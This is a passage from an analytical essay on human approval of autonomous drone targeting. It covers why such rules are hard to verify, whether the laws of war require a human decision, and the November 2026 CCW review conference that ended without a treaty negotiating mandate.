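| Restraint | Gain from breaking it | Private risk | Can a rival see a breach? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear launch | Small if the arsenal can survive an attack | Enormous | Rarely | Largely, as far as outsiders know |
| No blinding lasers | Small | Small | Often, from injuries and captured devices | Yes |
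| No gas between the main powers in Europe | Possibly large at first | Moderate | Yes, at once | Yes |
| No gas against China | Moderate | Small | Yes, but China couldn't retaliate in kind | No |
| A person approves each drone's target | Growing as jamming spreads | Moderate | Rarely | Still undecided |

A state that drops human approval of drone targets does not face the enormous risk to itself that protects nuclear launch rules. Rivals also can't see the breach, whereas they could see the use of gas, which made threats of retaliation credible. If the competition hypothesis is right, a human-involvement rule should be weakest for drone targeting.

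A drone that waits for its operator's approval can be physically identical to one that doesn't. Inspecting the drone would reveal little about its later behaviour, because the army could load different software overnight. A demonstration wouldn't help either, since the army could leave the approval step switched on for the visit.

A drone's hardware sometimes gives a clue about whether a person approved its target. The Russian drones in the attack on Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, so nobody could have approved their final targets in flight. But finding an antenna wouldn't show that someone did, because the drone might never have used it.

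The inspectors could ask to read the code. They would learn much more from it, but they would also learn what the drone recognises as a tank, which decoys fool it and how it copes with jamming. An enemy could use that knowledge in the next battle. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. Often no level of inspection satisfies both requirements, so the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

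Software worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the part of the weapon that proves compliance is also the part most worth hiding. Rivals can often count missile silos by satellite, and the count reveals only a number. Proving that an officer really approves each target may require disclosing the weapon's code, its communications records and the officer's working conditions.

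Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could regulate physical features or observable behaviour instead of algorithms. A treaty might, for example, ban armed drones that lack a radio or cable link, or keep uncrewed ships a certain distance from a rival's fleet. Rivals could check such rules more easily. But the rules would only be substitutes for human involvement, and the ban on drones without a link would hurt an army whose links the enemy keeps jamming.

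States could also store a tamper-resistant record of each approval and open it only after a disputed attack. This would reveal much less than an inspection of the code. But the accused state would control the records until someone had enough leverage to demand them, and a record of a button press doesn't show that the officer thought about the target.

### Do the laws of war require a human decision?

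The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, still bind an army that is exempt from the AI Act. Governments wrote these laws for emergencies, so no general clause lets a state suspend them because it is at war. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, allows a state to depart from some of its duties in wartime. A few of the laws of war, such as the rules on destroying property, make exceptions for military necessity, but an army can't use necessity to justify breaking the rest.

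These laws require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. The main modern text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

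None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. Some lawyers argue that the wording implies it, because only people can "plan or decide" in a way that makes them legally responsible, and because weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgment. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military, which is hard to do if nobody is monitoring it.

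Others reply that a commander can do all this before launch. Armies have long used homing missiles that nobody can call back, and lawyers haven't treated every such missile as illegal. On this view, the commander who sends a drone into the valley to destroy tanks has decided to attack, and the attack's legality depends on whether that decision was reasonable given what the commander knew.

Whether a commander's decision before launch is enough depends largely on what counts as one attack. It may be enough if the whole mission is a single attack, but if each tank is a separate attack, someone arguably has to decide on each. I think current law requires a human decision at some point but allows that decision to be broad and early, much as the Pentagon's directive does.

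The law of armed conflict demands more than a human-involvement rule in one respect, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has complied with a rule that a human must make the final decision, but has probably not met this requirement if there was time to look at a recent photograph and the officer didn't. Enforcement is weak because the state whose forces carried out the attack usually investigates it and controls most of the evidence.

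### What did governments agree in Geneva?

Governments disagree about whether this law is enough. At the CCW's November 2026 review conference, Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while most participating governments thought it was never designed for automated targeting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one.

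The CCW's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, described the last night's bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

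The countries approved this version on 21 November. It gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The countries will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted, and they did not commit to any particular level of human control. Because the experts must work by consensus, Russia and the United States can each block a binding text again in 2028.

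The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

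Of the two governments blamed for the result, the United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty, while Russia raised procedural objections and, by Løvold's account, held out longest against the word "negotiate". Both are developing these weapons and have powerful rivals, so the competition hypothesis predicts their resistance. Most of the seven countries behind the proposal would give up much less than either.

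Pakistan fits the pattern less well. It borders a nuclear-armed rival, yet it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 and told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision. It might be acting on principle, but it might also expect India, which has a much larger economy, to win a race to build such weapons, in which case a ban would serve Pakistan's interests.

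Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. Without a Russian or American veto, they could write a clear requirement for human control. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine ban.
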